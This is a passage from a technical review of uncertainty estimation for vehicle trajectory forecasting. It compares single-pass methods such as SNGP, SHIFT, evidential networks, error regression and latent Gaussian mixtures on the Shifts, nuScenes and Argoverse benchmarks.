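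The split hardly matters for predicting errors. Mucsányi and colleagues found that nearly all methods were about equally good at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. On ImageNet, the quality of these rankings barely changed as distortions lowered the classifier's accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10, the rankings got worse as accuracy fell, so their quality may depend on how varied the training data is. The nuScenes forecasters resembled the CIFAR-10 classifiers more, since their uncertainty usually tracked error less closely in corrupted scenes.

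How much entanglement is tolerable depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a developer uses epistemic uncertainty to select recordings for training, a false alarm means that someone labels an ordinary junction unnecessarily. If a vehicle uses the same score to request a human takeover, a false alarm may leave it stationary in traffic, and a missed alarm may cause a crash. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* warns that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and recommends checking it against outside data. For a forecaster, this data would be recorded outcomes from the kinds of places where the vehicle will drive.

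## Estimating both kinds of uncertainty in one forward pass

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by running several networks on the same scene, which multiplies the computation. Other methods need only one forward pass, which is a single run through one network. Distance-based methods measure how far a scene's features lie from those of the training scenes. Evidential methods train the network to output a measure of how much evidence supports its probabilities.

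### Keeping unlike scenes apart in the encoder

An ordinary classifier becomes more confident as a scene's features move away from the boundary between two classes. Features that resemble no training scene can lie far from that boundary, so the classifier may be very confident where it has no data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, showed this on two-dimensional test problems, where deep ensembles and dropout both assigned low uncertainty to points far from any training example. They also proved that the best worst-case policy is to trust the classifier on familiar inputs and give every class the same probability on unfamiliar ones. A network can approximate this policy only if its output depends on the distance from the training data.

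The spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) method limits how much a network's encoder can stretch or shrink the distances between scenes, and replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

Squashing is the greater danger for a novelty score. Suppose an encoder ignores which way a vehicle's body points, because the direction of travel is usually enough for a forecast. It would then give the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix nearly the same features as an ordinary pickup, and no output layer could tell them apart. The name for this is feature collapse. To prevent it, the features $h(x)$ of any two scenes should satisfy

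$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $L_1$ limits the squashing and $L_2$ the stretching.

SNGP is meant for networks in which each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $\alpha < 1$, the whole block multiplies them by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. Spectral normalization enforces the limit on $g$. After every training step, it estimates the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector, and scales the weights down if that factor is too large.

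The guarantee weakens with depth. With $\alpha=0.5$ and ten blocks, two scenes could end up a thousandth as far apart as they started, or 58 times as far. In practice the limit may also be set above 1, where the proof no longer excludes collapse. The experiments in *probly* set it to 6. Liu and colleagues left the limit adjustable because other parts of a network can rescale the stretch. Spectral normalization therefore makes feature collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

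### A variance that grows away from the training features

A Gaussian process represents a whole range of functions that fit the training data. The functions agree near the data and spread out elsewhere, and their variance measures the spread. An exact calculation would be too slow for a large dataset, so SNGP converts the features into a long vector $\Phi$ of cosines with random, fixed settings. It then computes

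$$\operatorname{var}(x)=\Phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\Phi,\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=I+\sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^{\top}$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the vector for training scene $i$. Each training scene reduces the variance for scenes with similar features. The weight $w_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$ when the network predicts a class with probability $p_i$. For a network that predicts numbers such as coordinates, it can simply be 1.

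For example, suppose 99 training scenes all have the same features, and each has a weight of 1. At a distance $d$ from them, the variance is $1-0.99\,e^{-d^2}$, which is 0.01 at the training scenes, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The variance levels off as the distance grows, so beyond a certain point it can't be used to tell an odd scene from a very odd one. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, nevertheless describes the variance as proportional to the distance.

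Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks on image classification. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, SNGP scored 0.990 at detecting pictures of house numbers, where 1 is perfect, and the ensemble scored 0.964. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which are more similar to the training data, SNGP scored 0.905 and the ensemble 0.888. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 38.1 for the ensemble and 3.9 for an ordinary network. Both of SNGP's changes to the network contributed, since the Gaussian process alone scored 0.976 and 0.887 on the two tests, and spectral normalization alone scored 0.974 and 0.859. However, Liu and colleagues chose a detection score that works better for distance-aware networks, and the ensemble was more accurate on distorted photographs, classifying 77.9% correctly compared with 74.6% for SNGP.

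The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still counts SNGP among the strongest single-network methods. It also notes that several quite different networks may fit the training data equally well, and that SNGP does not represent the uncertainty about which of them is right. An ensemble samples a few of these networks.

### Second place in the Shifts challenge

Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021) took second place in the competition by running an SNGP model alongside their forecaster, as described in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*. They first trained an encoder to forecast, then a Gaussian-process layer on top of it to predict one path per vehicle, written as 50 coordinates. For the waiting car at the T-junction, that path might well run into the kerb, but this does no harm because they use only the variance, and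 a second network supplies the five trajectories. They applied spectral normalization to a single layer between the encoder and the Gaussian process, so nothing limited squashing inside the encoder itself.

The variance in this version depends only on the features of the training scenes, not on what the vehicles did next. If 99 cars with the same features had waited at the junction, the variance for the next one would be 0.01 whether they had all turned left or some had turned right. The variance is therefore low at a familiar junction even when the driver is unpredictable, so it is suitable as a novelty score but not as an error score.

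In the classification version the outcomes do matter, but in an unhelpful direction. With 100 identical training scenes, the formula gives a variance of 0.04 if the network predicts 50/50 and 0.50 if it predicts 99/1, because near-certain predictions have tiny weights. The more ambiguous scene gets the lower variance. (This is the variance of the raw class scores. Its effect on a probability near 99% is small.)

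Still, higher variance tended to go with higher cNLL on the development set, likely because common scenes are often easy. The encoder's features grouped vehicles by type of motion, and stationary cars, which are numerous and simple to forecast, presumably fill a dense region with low variance. Pustynnikov and Eremeev conclude that their model can detect out-of-distribution examples, but they report only forecast errors and R-AUC, neither of which measures that ability separately.

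Suk and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via a Single Inference from a Single Model*, argue that SNGP cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A simple remedy is to estimate ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty) from the forecast and novelty (epistemic uncertainty) from the features. Their network sorts a vehicle's future speed and heading into classes. They use the entropy of the class probabilities as the aleatoric estimate and base the epistemic estimate on the density of training examples around the scene's features.

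On data from the CARLA simulator, Suk and Kim report an AUROC of 99.8% for the epistemic score on speed, compared with 98.4% for an ensemble of eight networks, 76.0% for an ensemble of four, and 49.2% for dropout. Their single network took 0.034 seconds per run, compared with 0.111 seconds for the eight-network ensemble and 0.735 seconds for dropout. Scores so close to 100% suggest that the unfamiliar data was easy to recognize, so the gaps between the methods would probably be different in real traffic.

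### SHIFT: fixed trajectories, scene-dependent noise and driving rules

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) extends SNGP into a forecaster named SHIFT, which is unrelated to the Shifts benchmark. SHIFT builds on CoverNet, a network that chooses from a fixed list of paths. The list contains 415 typical six-second paths, found by clustering the paths in the training data. The network takes an overhead picture of the scene, with one second of past movement, and gives each path a probability.

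An ordinary SNGP layer would provide only the epistemic part. SHIFT adds noise whose size depends on the scene, a combination that comes from *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021):

$$u=g(x)+\varepsilon(x),\qquad p(y\mid x)=\mathbb E\left[\operatorname{softmax}(u)\right]$$

Here $g$ contains the Gaussian process's score for each path, and its variance is the epistemic estimate. The noise $\varepsilon$ is the aleatoric estimate, and it can be correlated across paths, so that the scores of two similar left turns rise and fall together. To get the final probabilities, the software samples $u$ many times, repeating only the output layer. The term "aleatoric" fits $\varepsilon$ only loosely, because if $g$ gives a left and a right turn equal scores, the forecast is 50/50 even without noise, and uncertainty about the driver's choice need not appear in $\varepsilon$.

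SHIFT also learns from traffic rules before it learns from drivers:

1. A language model turns a rule written in plain English into a short program, which a person checks.
2. The program marks which of the 415 paths obey the rule in each training scene.
3. The network trains on these marks.
4. The network then trains on the paths that drivers really took, with a penalty for moving its output weights away from the values it learned in step 3. The penalty is highest for the weights that the rules pinned down most precisely.

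The rules are to stay within the road boundaries, stop at red lights, give way at yield and stop signs, and let pedestrians cross. In the variance formula, training on these rules counts like extra data, so it lowers the estimate of epistemic uncertainty before the network has seen any driver's choices. This is a risk where drivers often ignore a rule, and Manas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are not guaranteed to reflect how people drive.

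They tested SHIFT on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. The comparison models are SNGP forecasters without the noise term, following earlier work by Schlauch, Wirth and Klein, in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*. The table gives the ADE of the most probable path in metres, averaged over five training runs:

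| Training data → test data | SNGP, no rules | SNGP with rules | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All → all | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| 50% → all | 4.57 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| 10% → all | 5.00 | 4.69 | 4.60 |
| Boston → Boston | 4.50 | 4.39 | 4.27 |
| Singapore → Boston | 5.36 | 5.17 | 4.97 |
| Singapore → Singapore | 4.43 | 4.35 | 4.28 |
| Boston → Singapore | 4.82 | 4.65 | 4.48 |

Trained on a tenth of the data, SHIFT was almost as accurate as the plain SNGP model trained on all of it. SHIFT's error was 5% higher in Singapore and 16% higher in Boston when it had not been trained in that city. For the plain SNGP model, the increases were 9% and 19%.

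Rules helped most when data was scarce. With all the data, SHIFT without any rules already reached 4.22 metres, so most of its advantage over plain SNGP came from the noise term. (Manas and colleagues credit the road-boundary rule with better calibration, but in their own results it raised the negative log-likelihood slightly, from 3.19 to 3.20.)

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.05 for CoverNet, 0.03 for both SNGP models and 0.02 for SHIFT. The difference between 0.03 and 0.02 is no larger than the variation between training runs, and these figures cover only the full dataset. On the transfer from Boston to Singapore, SHIFT's negative log-likelihood was 3.47 and that of SNGP with rules was 3.46, so the extra noise term did not improve the probabilities there. The experiments are good evidence that SHIFT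 forecasts better after a move to a new city, but none of the metrics measures whether the epistemic variance was higher there, so they don't show whether SHIFT can detect the change.

### Probability and evidence as separate outputs

Evidential networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of outcome probabilities is, rather than a single set of probabilities. For $K$ outcomes, the parameters are positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ that sum to $\alpha_0$. The expected probability of outcome $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, and $\alpha_0$ measures the amount of evidence.

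For the car at the T-junction, the parameters (1, 1) mean that every frequency of left turns from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. An observer who starts with (1, 1) and sees 49 cars turn left and 49 turn right ends with (50, 50).

| | (1, 1) | (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected probability of a left turn | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of that probability | 29 points | 5 points |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.72 bits | 0.99 bits |
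| Epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) | 0.28 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Lack of evidence, $K/\alpha_0$ | 1 | 0.02 |
| Expected probability after one more left turn | 67% | 50.5% |

An ordinary network would output 50/50 in both cases. The evidential output shows that one more car would change the first forecast a lot and the second hardly at all. A planner could slow down for both cars and send only the first recording to the training team.

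### Evidence from the density of training scenes

The difficulty is getting a network to output a sensible amount of evidence. Itkina and Kochenderfer base it on density in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, published in its final form in 2023. Like SHIFT, their forecaster builds on CoverNet, with 64 fixed paths. For each path $c$, the parameter is

$$\alpha_c=1+N_c\,r(z\mid c)$$

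Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples that followed path $c$, $z$ contains the scene's features, and $r$ is the density of those examples at $z$. A normalizing flow, a network that outputs proper probability densities, estimates $r$. The density for each path must integrate to 1, which fixes the total evidence the model can assign. Assigning a lot to familiar scenes leaves little for unfamiliar ones, so training needs no out-of-distribution examples. Far from all the data, every parameter falls to 1 and $\alpha_0$ falls to 64.

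These amounts are meaningful only for comparing scenes, not as literal counts. If the encoder halved all distances in a four-dimensional feature space, the densities would rise sixteenfold, and the evidence with them, without any new recordings.

Itkina and Kochenderfer also divide the evidence by source. The network has three sets of four features, one set each for the vehicle's past movement, the map, and the surrounding traffic. During training, a decoder must be able to reconstruct each part of the input from its set, which keeps each set tied to its own source. In one example, a fast car in dense traffic, there was almost no evidence for the car's past movement but plenty for the surrounding traffic. In another, a roundabout lowered the evidence for the map. Engineers can use these differences to decide what driving data to record next.

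The final parameters are the unweighted average of the three sets, which can hide a problem in one of them. If two sources each have evidence of 1,000 and the map has the minimum of 64, the average is 688, about 31% below the normal level. A planner should therefore monitor the three values separately.

The researchers tested the evidence as a novelty score on two distribution shifts in the nuScenes dataset. In the first, the model trained on vehicles that had travelled less than 10 metres in the past second (an average speed below 36 km/h), and the unfamiliar vehicles were faster. In the second, it trained on scenes from Singapore without roundabouts or big streets, and the unfamiliar scenes came from Boston and had roundabouts.

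| Novelty score | AUROC, faster vehicles | AUROC, Boston roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from three sources | 95.5% | 83.8% |
| Evidence from one set of features | 91.9% | 75.6% |
| Disagreement among ten networks | 91.3% | 55.3% |
| Disagreement among five networks | 69.3% | 55.2% |
| Highest path probability, five networks | 21.8% | 78.6% |

The speed test is easy because the vehicle's past movement is one of the inputs, so a rule that flags anything above 36 km/h would score 100%. The map test is harder, partly because some of the Boston scenes show ordinary straight roads. There the evidence scored almost 30 points higher than the ensembles' disagreement, but only about 5 points higher than the highest path probability from the ensemble of five, an ordinary measure of confidence that reached 78.6%. That measure failed badly on faster vehicles, where the ensemble's confidence was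 higher than for slow ones, so the evidence was at least more consistent.

On familiar scenes in the speed test, the evidence separated correct from incorrect choices of path less well than the model's plain probabilities did, with an AUROC of 62.1% against 65.2%. The forecasts also became less accurate. The ADE of the most probable path was 4.71 metres, compared with 4.33 for the original CoverNet and 4.24 for five networks.

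### Evidential forecasts without a fixed list of paths

Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, let the network generate its own modes. A Dirichlet distribution covers the modes' probabilities. For each coordinate at each time step, the network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a range of possible bell curves. The number $\gamma$ is the predicted position, and the others give

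$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\nu}$$

in square metres. The value of $\nu$ acts like a number of observations, so a higher $\nu$ means less epistemic uncertainty.

Marvi and colleagues combine the two parts into a single score by adding them, averaging over the time steps and modes, and multiplying by the lack of evidence about the modes, $K/\alpha_0$. The formula has no term for how far apart the modes are or how evenly the probability is divided among them. If the network predicts a left turn and a right turn for the waiting car, each with a narrow spread and plenty of evidence, the score is low even though the car's direction is uncertain.

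On Argoverse 2, the evidential model forecast more accurately than an ensemble or the unmodified forecaster, with a minimum ADE of 0.83 metres against 0.91 and 1.06. With evidential regression alone, R-AUC on weighted ADE was 1.09, compared with 1.13 for the unmodified forecaster and 1.19 for the ensemble. This lower R-AUC seems to come from more accurate forecasts, because all three models ranked their errors about equally well. The ratio of R-AUC to mean error was 0.38 for the evidential model, 0.39 for the unmodified forecaster and 0.37 for the ensemble, while random uncertainty scores would give 0.5.

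The Dirichlet part made the probabilities better calibrated. On the older Argoverse 1 dataset, the expected calibration error fell from 0.05 to below 0.01, and on Argoverse 2 it was 0.01. However, weighted ADE on Argoverse 2 rose from 2.87 to 2.98 metres, which is unsurprising because this measure rewards overconfidence.

The score was also useful for choosing training data. Marvi and colleagues trained a model on half of Argoverse 2 and then added another quarter of the dataset. When they added the scenes with the highest uncertainty, weighted ADE fell to 2.77 metres, compared with 2.92 for a random choice. This error was slightly lower than with the full dataset, although the extra 40 rounds of training may explain some of the difference. They did not test the score on unfamiliar scenes.

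### How the loss and regulariser set the evidence

Training data typically include each scene only once, with one outcome and no label for how much evidence the network should assign to it. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue that the evidence therefore reflects the training loss and its regulariser, an added term that discourages extreme outputs. They compare this evidence with a natural reference, the variation in predictions if the same network were trained on other samples of the same size, and conclude that evidential networks do not reproduce that variation.

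The losses fall into two groups. An inner loss averages over the Dirichlet distribution first and then scores the resulting probability. For a junction where half the drivers turn left, Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a negative log-likelihood of 0.693, so the loss does not depend on the amount of evidence. An outer loss scores every possible probability and then averages the scores. It is 1.00 for (1, 1), 0.698 for (50, 50) and 0.693 for unlimited evidence, so more evidence always lowers it. In both groups, something other than the data has to determine the amount of evidence.

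That something is usually the regulariser. A common choice is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from (1, 1). If one adds it to the outer loss and lets the network choose its parameters freely, the best values for the waiting car are

$$\alpha_{\text{left}}=\alpha_{\text{right}}=1+\frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

A $\lambda$ of 1 gives (1.5, 1.5), and a $\lambda$ of 1/98 gives (50, 50). These values don't depend on the number of recordings, so ten cars and ten million cars lead to the same evidence. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) make the same objection more generally in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They argue that the learned epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data.

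The regression loss that Marvi and colleagues use has a similar gap. Its main term depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, which fixes the sum of the two kinds of uncertainty but not the split. With $\alpha$ held constant, 4 square metres could be 3.96 aleatoric and 0.04 epistemic, or 2 and 2, and the fit to the data would be identical. The regulariser determines the split, and one of its terms favours a small $\nu$, which means a larger epistemic share. Their final score avoids this problem because it adds the two parts together, but a novelty score based on the epistemic part alone would not. Suk and Kim likewise regard evidential regression as a heuristic.

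Other criticism concerns how the regulariser affects training. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, suspect that the divergence term ties the aleatoric and epistemic estimates together. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, found that evidential classifiers learn nothing from examples to which they assign zero evidence, which helps explain why they are often less accurate than ordinary classifiers. Their new regulariser largely fixes this problem, but it does not give the evidence a meaning in terms of data.

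The main reply is that many uses, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing training data, need only a ranking, as Jürgens and colleagues themselves point out. A score can rank scenes well even if its scale is arbitrary, and the results on Boston roundabouts and on choosing Argoverse scenes support this. Itkina and Kochenderfer have an additional defence, because feature density, not just the loss, determines where their method assigns high evidence.

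Shen and colleagues accept that evidential methods can work well in practice, but say they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. They recommend adding uncertainty about the model itself. This improved the results but required more computation, which a single pass is supposed to save. Because an evidence value of 50 does not mean that the model has seen 50 similar cars, developers must set any alarm threshold in a vehicle by testing on recorded scenes.

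### Cost, training data and fixed trajectories

| Method | Work per forecast | Needs OOD scenes for training | Fixed set of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP in the Shifts challenge | One pass each through a forecaster and an uncertainty network | No | No |
| SHIFT | 7.4 ms, against 5.6 ms for CoverNet | No | Yes, 415 |
| Evidence from density (Itkina and Kochenderfer) | One pass | No | Yes, 64 |
| Evidential modes and positions (Marvi and colleagues) | 5.6 ms, almost nine times faster than sampling-based methods | No | No |

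The times come from different computers and datasets, so only those in the same row are comparable. All four methods avoid most of the computation needed to run an ensemble, but they require extra work during development. Pustynnikov and Eremeev found SNGP tricky to tune because it is sensitive to the batch size and the amount of data. Itkina and Kochenderfer describe normalizing flows as brittle, slow to train and hard to scale beyond a few features, which limits how much detail about a scene the evidence can reflect.

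Some evidential classifiers require out-of-distribution examples in training. Jürgens and colleagues list several, including a 2018 method by Malinin and Gales that uses such examples in its regulariser. This is hard to do well in traffic, because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar scene in advance. A network trained to assign low evidence to scenes from Tel Aviv might learn to recognise Tel Aviv and still assign high evidence to a pickup being towed backwards.

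A fixed set of paths makes forecasting a classification problem, which suits the Dirichlet distribution and the original SNGP. It also puts a lower limit on the error, because the real path may lie some distance from every path in the set. If a driver makes a U-turn and the set contains none, the forecast will be wrong whatever probabilities the model assigns. A larger set reduces this error but leaves fewer training examples for each path, so density-based evidence becomes less reliable for rare manoeuvres.

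## Separate detectors for novelty and prediction error

Another way to assess a forecast is to attach small detectors to the forecaster's features without changing the forecaster itself. Wiederer and colleagues attached one detector for the novelty score and another for the error score. The error detector uses error regression, in which a network learns from recorded forecasts to predict the size of the forecaster's error.

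### Learning to predict the forecaster's error

Prediction error is easier to learn than epistemic uncertainty because recordings provide training labels for it. Five seconds after a forecast, the recording shows where the car went, so the true error of every recorded forecast is known. Epistemic uncertainty has no such label, since it is not a property of the data, as *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out.

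Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer (2021), in *Transformer based trajectory prediction*, used error regression to win the Shifts competition. Their software draws the scene as an image with many channels, and a transformer, a network that relates every part of its input to every other part, turns the image into features. A decoder then outputs five paths, their probabilities and one extra number, the uncertainty score $\hat U$. During training, the network also minimises

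$$\mathcal L_{\text{uncertainty}}=\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\left(\mathrm{NLL}-\hat U\right)^2}$$

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood that the forecast received on each training example. Suppose the car at the T-junction turns left, the forecast gets an NLL of 20, and $\hat U$ was 12. Training then pushes $\hat U$ up for scenes like this one. Since the network cannot foresee how each forecast will turn out, it does best by outputting the average NLL for similar scenes.

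The winning R-AUC on cNLL was 2.57, against 2.62 for the SNGP entry by Pustynnikov and Eremeev, whose forecasts were slightly more accurate. Postnikov and colleagues credit their more reliable uncertainty scores, but a margin of 2% suggests that the two methods were about equally good. Accuracy also decided much of the ranking. Dividing R-AUC by the mean cNLL gives 0.16 for the winner and 0.14 for the third-placed entry, where random scores would give 0.5. The third-placed entry lost because its mean cNLL was 57% higher. (The ratio is only a rough guide, since a few extreme errors can lower it.)

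In *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Li and Wang (2023) trained a forecaster, froze its weights, and then trained a second network to predict its error, the distance between the predicted and true positions at six moments over the next three seconds. The second network receives the forecaster's internal features and the predicted path. Including the path helped a little, and training both networks at once seems to have made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

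They measured each score by how much of the gap between a random order and a perfect order it closed. All the networks learned from a junction in China, and the researchers also tested them at one in Bulgaria:

| Score | Gap closed, Chinese junction | Gap closed, Bulgarian junction | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error regression | 92% | 76% | 10.7 ms |
| Ensemble of five networks | 89% | 74% | 36.8 ms |
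| Dropout, five samples | 87% | 69% | 36.7 ms |
| Error in reconstructing the past track | 83% | 69% | 11.3 ms |

Error regression lost 16 percentage points at the unfamiliar junction, the same as the ensemble, even though its score is learned from errors in familiar situations. It was weaker for pedestrians, closing 80% of the gap at the Chinese junction compared with 92% for small vehicles. The researchers attribute this to pedestrians moving more randomly and breaking rules unpredictably.

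### Training a forecaster so that its uncertainty follows its error

Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, add no error network. They change the forecaster's training so that its own log-likelihood becomes a better guide to its error. Two thresholds, one for error and one for certainty, sort the forecasts into four groups, and the method measures the share of forecasts whose certainty matches their accuracy:

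$$\mathrm{EaU}=\frac{n_{\text{accurate, certain}}+n_{\text{inaccurate, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

If 60 of 100 forecasts are accurate and certain, 10 are inaccurate and uncertain, and the other 30 are mismatched, EaU is 0.7. The training loss is the usual NLL plus a multiple of $-\log\mathrm{EaU}$. Because a network cannot learn from a count that changes in whole steps, each forecast contributes a smooth weight instead of 1. On Shifts, Kose and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if its ADE was below 1.6 metres.

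The measure has a flaw: a forecaster that is always wrong and always uncertain gets a perfect EaU of 1. The ordinary loss discourages this, but too weakly. When the researchers added the new loss to a behavioural-cloning forecaster, its weighted ADE rose from 1.48 to 1.88 metres. They then tripled the weight on forecasts that were both accurate and certain, which lowered weighted ADE to 1.46 metres and R-AUC on weighted ADE from 0.416 to 0.330. R-AUC dropped by 21% and the error by only 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from ranking the forecasts better. The correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.48 to 0.57.

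The method needs no extra computation while the car is driving, but developers must retrain the forecaster and tune two thresholds and the weight of the new loss. Error regression is easier to add to an existing forecaster. The R-AUC figures don't show which method ranks errors better, because the unmodified forecaster had a weighted ADE of 1.48 metres in these experiments and 1.16 metres in the original Shifts results. Kose and colleagues also did not test whether their uncertainty estimates could distinguish new cities from Moscow.

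### Two detectors on a frozen forecaster

Wiederer and colleagues combined error regression with a density model of the encoder's features. Their forecaster, HiVT*, is a modified version of the Hierarchical Vector Transformer. The training has two phases:

1. The forecaster learns to predict paths by minimising NLL over 64 passes through the Moscow training data.
2. The researchers freeze the encoder and decoder, so nothing that follows can change the forecasts.
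3. The encoder turns each road user's surroundings into a feature vector $h$ of 128 numbers.
4. A Gaussian mixture with six components learns where these vectors lie.
5. A three-layer network learns to predict the logarithm of the forecast's weighted ADE from the same vectors.

Steps 3 to 5 form the second phase. The mixture, which the researchers call a latent Gaussian mixture model because it describes the network's internal features, gives the novelty score

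$$\hat\alpha=-\log\sum_{c=1}^{6}\phi_c\,\mathcal N\left(h;\,\mu_c,\,\Sigma_c\right)$$

where component $c$ has weight $\phi_c$, centre $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, which describes how widely its features spread and how they vary together. The score is high where the training data was sparse. This mixture is separate from the one in the forecast, which describes where the car may go.

Expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure, fits the mixture by repeating two steps. It calculates the probability that each vector belongs to each component, then recomputes each component's weight, centre and covariance from the vectors, weighted by those probabilities. A simpler clustering method provides the starting point, and the procedure stops after at most 100 rounds.

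This calculation uses only familiar scenes, but unfamiliar ones influenced the number of components. Wiederer and colleagues tried eight values between 1 and 16 and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the Shifts development set, which contains labelled scenes from new cities. The evaluation cities are different, so the advantage from tuning on the development set is probably small.

The error network minimises the squared difference between its output and the true log error:

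$$\mathcal L_u=\left(\log \mathrm{wADE}-\hat e\right)^2$$

The logarithm narrows the range of values the network must output, but it also gives less weight to rare, large errors. Suppose 90% of drivers at a junction turn left and the forecast gives the left turn a probability of 90%. Using the earlier errors of 0.5 metres for the correct mode and 12 metres for the wrong one, the weighted ADE is 1.65 metres when a car turns left and 10.85 metres when it turns right. The average is 2.6 metres, but a network that predicts the logarithm as well as possible would output the equivalent of only 2.0 metres. A car whose forecast is always off by 2.2 metres would therefore get a higher error score, even though its average error is lower and a 10-metre error is far more dangerous. A planner that has to account for large errors would need a different target.

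A forecaster usually makes smaller errors on scenes it was trained on, so an error network that learns from those scenes may predict errors that are too low. This would distort the size of the predicted errors more than their ranking. Developers could avoid the problem by training the error network on scenes the forecaster was not trained on.

Both detectors are fast because they reuse features that the forecaster already computes. The mixture takes 0.05 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the error network takes 0.09 milliseconds on a graphics card. Together they add 0.14 milliseconds, or about 5%, to the forecaster's running time, while running five forecasters instead of one would add 400%.

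### Why one odd feature can go unnoticed

When one component accounts for nearly all of the density at $h$, the novelty score is approximately

$$\hat\alpha\approx\tfrac12 d^2+\tfrac12\log\lvert\Sigma_c\rvert-\log\phi_c+\text{constant}$$

where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the component's centre measured in units of its spread. With 128 features, $d^2$ averages 128 for scenes that fit the component, and it varies with a standard deviation of 16. If one feature lies five standard deviations from normal, $d^2$ rises by about 24 on average, which is only 1.5 times its ordinary variation. The mixture could therefore miss a scene that is extremely odd in a single respect, while many small and harmless differences could add up to a high score.

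The $\log\lvert\Sigma_c\rvert$ term is also a problem because it raises the novelty scores of scenes in wide components. If one component is twice as wide as another in every feature, its scenes score 89 points higher at the same Mahalanobis distance. A familiar but varied group, such as cars turning at large junctions, may therefore get higher novelty scores than an unfamiliar scene that falls inside a narrow group, such as parked cars. These scores reflect density correctly, but the term does not help to separate new cities from Moscow.

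The detectors also cannot use information that never reaches the encoder. HiVT* does not receive a vehicle's orientation, although Shifts provides it, so a pickup towed backwards would have the same track as one driving forwards. Only other signs, such as how closely the pickup follows the tow truck, could raise the novelty score.

### The crossed result on Shifts

The fairest comparison uses the same forecaster for every score. Wiederer and colleagues tested five scores on HiVT*, and also gave the R-AUC on weighted ADE for random and perfect orders. The last column is the share of the gap between 0.536 and 0.190 that each score closes:

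| Score | AUROC | R-AUC | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 0.536 | 0% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 56.8% | 0.440 | 28% |
| Average confidence of the paths | 54.6% | 0.440 | 28% |
| SNGP variance | 52.6% | 0.265 | 78% |
| Error regression | 52.3% | 0.232 | 88% |
| NLL under the forecaster's own mixture | 50.3% | 0.244 | 84% |
| Perfect order | not given | 0.190 | 100% |

The Gaussian mixture was the best of the five methods at recognising new cities but tied for last at ranking errors. Error regression ranked errors best, but it was little better than guessing at recognising new cities. Wiederer and colleagues conclude that one method is not enough for both tasks, and their final system reports the mixture's novelty score alongside the regression's error score.

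The fifth score measures how widely the forecaster spreads its own predictions. It needs no extra network and closes 84% of the gap, so a developer whose forecaster already predicts a spread would gain only about 4 percentage points from error regression.

SNGP's results are also unexpected. It ranked errors well but hardly detected new cities, even though its variance is supposed to grow with distance from the training data, which should make it a novelty score. This is probably because common scenes tend to be easy, as the competition entry had already suggested. It is unclear why the Gaussian mixture follows error so much less closely, since it uses the same encoder.

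Earlier entries used different forecasters, so their R-AUC partly reflects how accurate those were. Dividing it by the mean weighted ADE makes the rankings roughly comparable, with 0.5 for random scores:

| Forecaster and score | AUROC | Mean weighted ADE | R-AUC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one network | 52.8% | 1.16 m | 0.293 | 0.25 |
| Behavioural cloning, five networks | 52.1% | 1.08 m | 0.258 | 0.24 |
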